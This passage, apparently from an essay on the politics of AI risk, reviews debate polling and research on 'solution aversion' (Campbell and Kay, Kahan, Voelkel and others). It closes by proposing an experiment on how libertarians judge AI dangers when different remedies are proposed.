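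The voting method has problems. A writer on Econlib who had won such a debate points out that a speaker whose position has no supporters at the start cannot lose. Epstein, the forum's director, explains in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that people can also cheat by voting insincerely the first time. He treats any margin below five points as a dead heat, and 14 of the first 60 debates ended that way. Reason's *How Can The Libertarian Party Effect Real Change?* reports that in a debate about the Libertarian Party's candidates in 2019, one side gained 20 points and the other 16.8, which is a dead heat by that standard.

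In June 2023, a more general audience in Toronto watched a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, according to Munk Debates (2023), which organised it. People who buy a ticket to a debate have probably thought about the subject already, and an evening of argument may change their minds less than a shocking event would.

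No vote was held at the debate between Joe Allen and Joe Lonsdale in Dallas in September 2026, but Smith judged that Allen had dominated it. Allen called AI systems "algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies", and talked about children and failing schools. Lonsdale suggested that campaigns from China were behind some of the complaints. One reporter's impression is weak evidence, but it fits the message tests, in which concrete harms moved conservatives more than promises of growth. Allen's comparison of AI to immigrants won over a hard-right crowd, but it would repel many libertarians, who tend to favour open immigration.

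### Solution aversion and the lesson from climate change

People sometimes doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion in a 2014 paper. In one of their experiments, all participants read a scientific forecast that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the twenty-first century. Some then read about regulation as the remedy, and others about free-market technology. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the remedy was regulation and 55% when it was free-market technology. Democrats' answers hardly changed.

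The effect is not limited to the right. In another of Campbell and Kay's experiments, supporters of gun control played down the danger of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was making guns easier to own. So a safety advocate who dislikes markets might also underrate a danger that markets could fix.

Later research on climate change supports parts of the idea. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2015) asked Americans and Britons to judge a climate change study after reading about either geoengineering, which means altering the climate with technology, or stricter limits on emissions. People who had read about geoengineering were less divided over whether the study was sound. This experiment comes closer than most to testing libertarians, because Kahan's team measured how strongly people objected to government interference in their lives. Graham Dixon and colleagues (2017) found that messages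 about free-market solutions made American conservatives more willing to accept that humans cause climate change.

Larger tests have found smaller effects. Jan Voelkel and colleagues tried to replicate the results of three frequently cited climate messages and found little evidence that they persuaded anyone. They then tested ten well-known approaches on more than 13,000 Americans. Six changed attitudes, but only by one to four percentage points, and none made people donate more to environmental causes. An effect as large as the 33-point gap in Campbell and Kay's experiment would be extraordinary outside the laboratory.

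Solution aversion may also be more reasonable than it looks. James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that many such experiments cannot distinguish wishful thinking from distrust of a source. A libertarian who hears about a new danger from someone who also proposes a new agency may suspect that the speaker wanted the agency first and found the danger afterwards. That suspicion is fair if it makes him check the evidence, but it is not itself evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

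Republicans in general show little sign of solution aversion on AI. They support most of the proposed rules, so they have less reason to deny the danger. Hatz and colleagues found that Republican and Democratic officials expected AI to have similar effects, even though they disagreed about policy. If dislike of regulation had distorted the Republicans' view of the problem, they would likely have expected less harm than the Democrats did.

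Strict libertarians are more likely to show the effect, because they object to nearly every remedy except liability. Dean Ball complains that libertarians deny catastrophic risk, which looks very much like this effect. But some of the people he has in mind may have examined the evidence and found it weak, others may accept the danger but reject the rules on principle, and only an experiment could tell these groups apart.

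A simple experiment could test whether solution aversion affects how libertarians judge AI dangers. Researchers would randomly assign libertarians to two groups and describe the same danger to both. They would tell one group that the remedy was federal licensing and the other that it was strict liability, then ask both how serious the danger was. If solution aversion affected their answers, the liability group would rate the danger as more serious. A third group, told about the danger but no remedy, would show whether liability increases concern or licensing reduces it.

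No one appears to have done this for AI, and cost may be one reason. Reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points would require about 400 people in each of the two main groups. If 7% of adults are libertarians, researchers would have to screen more than 11,000 people to find that many. The Cato Institute or *Reason* could recruit them far more cheaply from their own readers, although those readers probably have firmer views than most libertarians.
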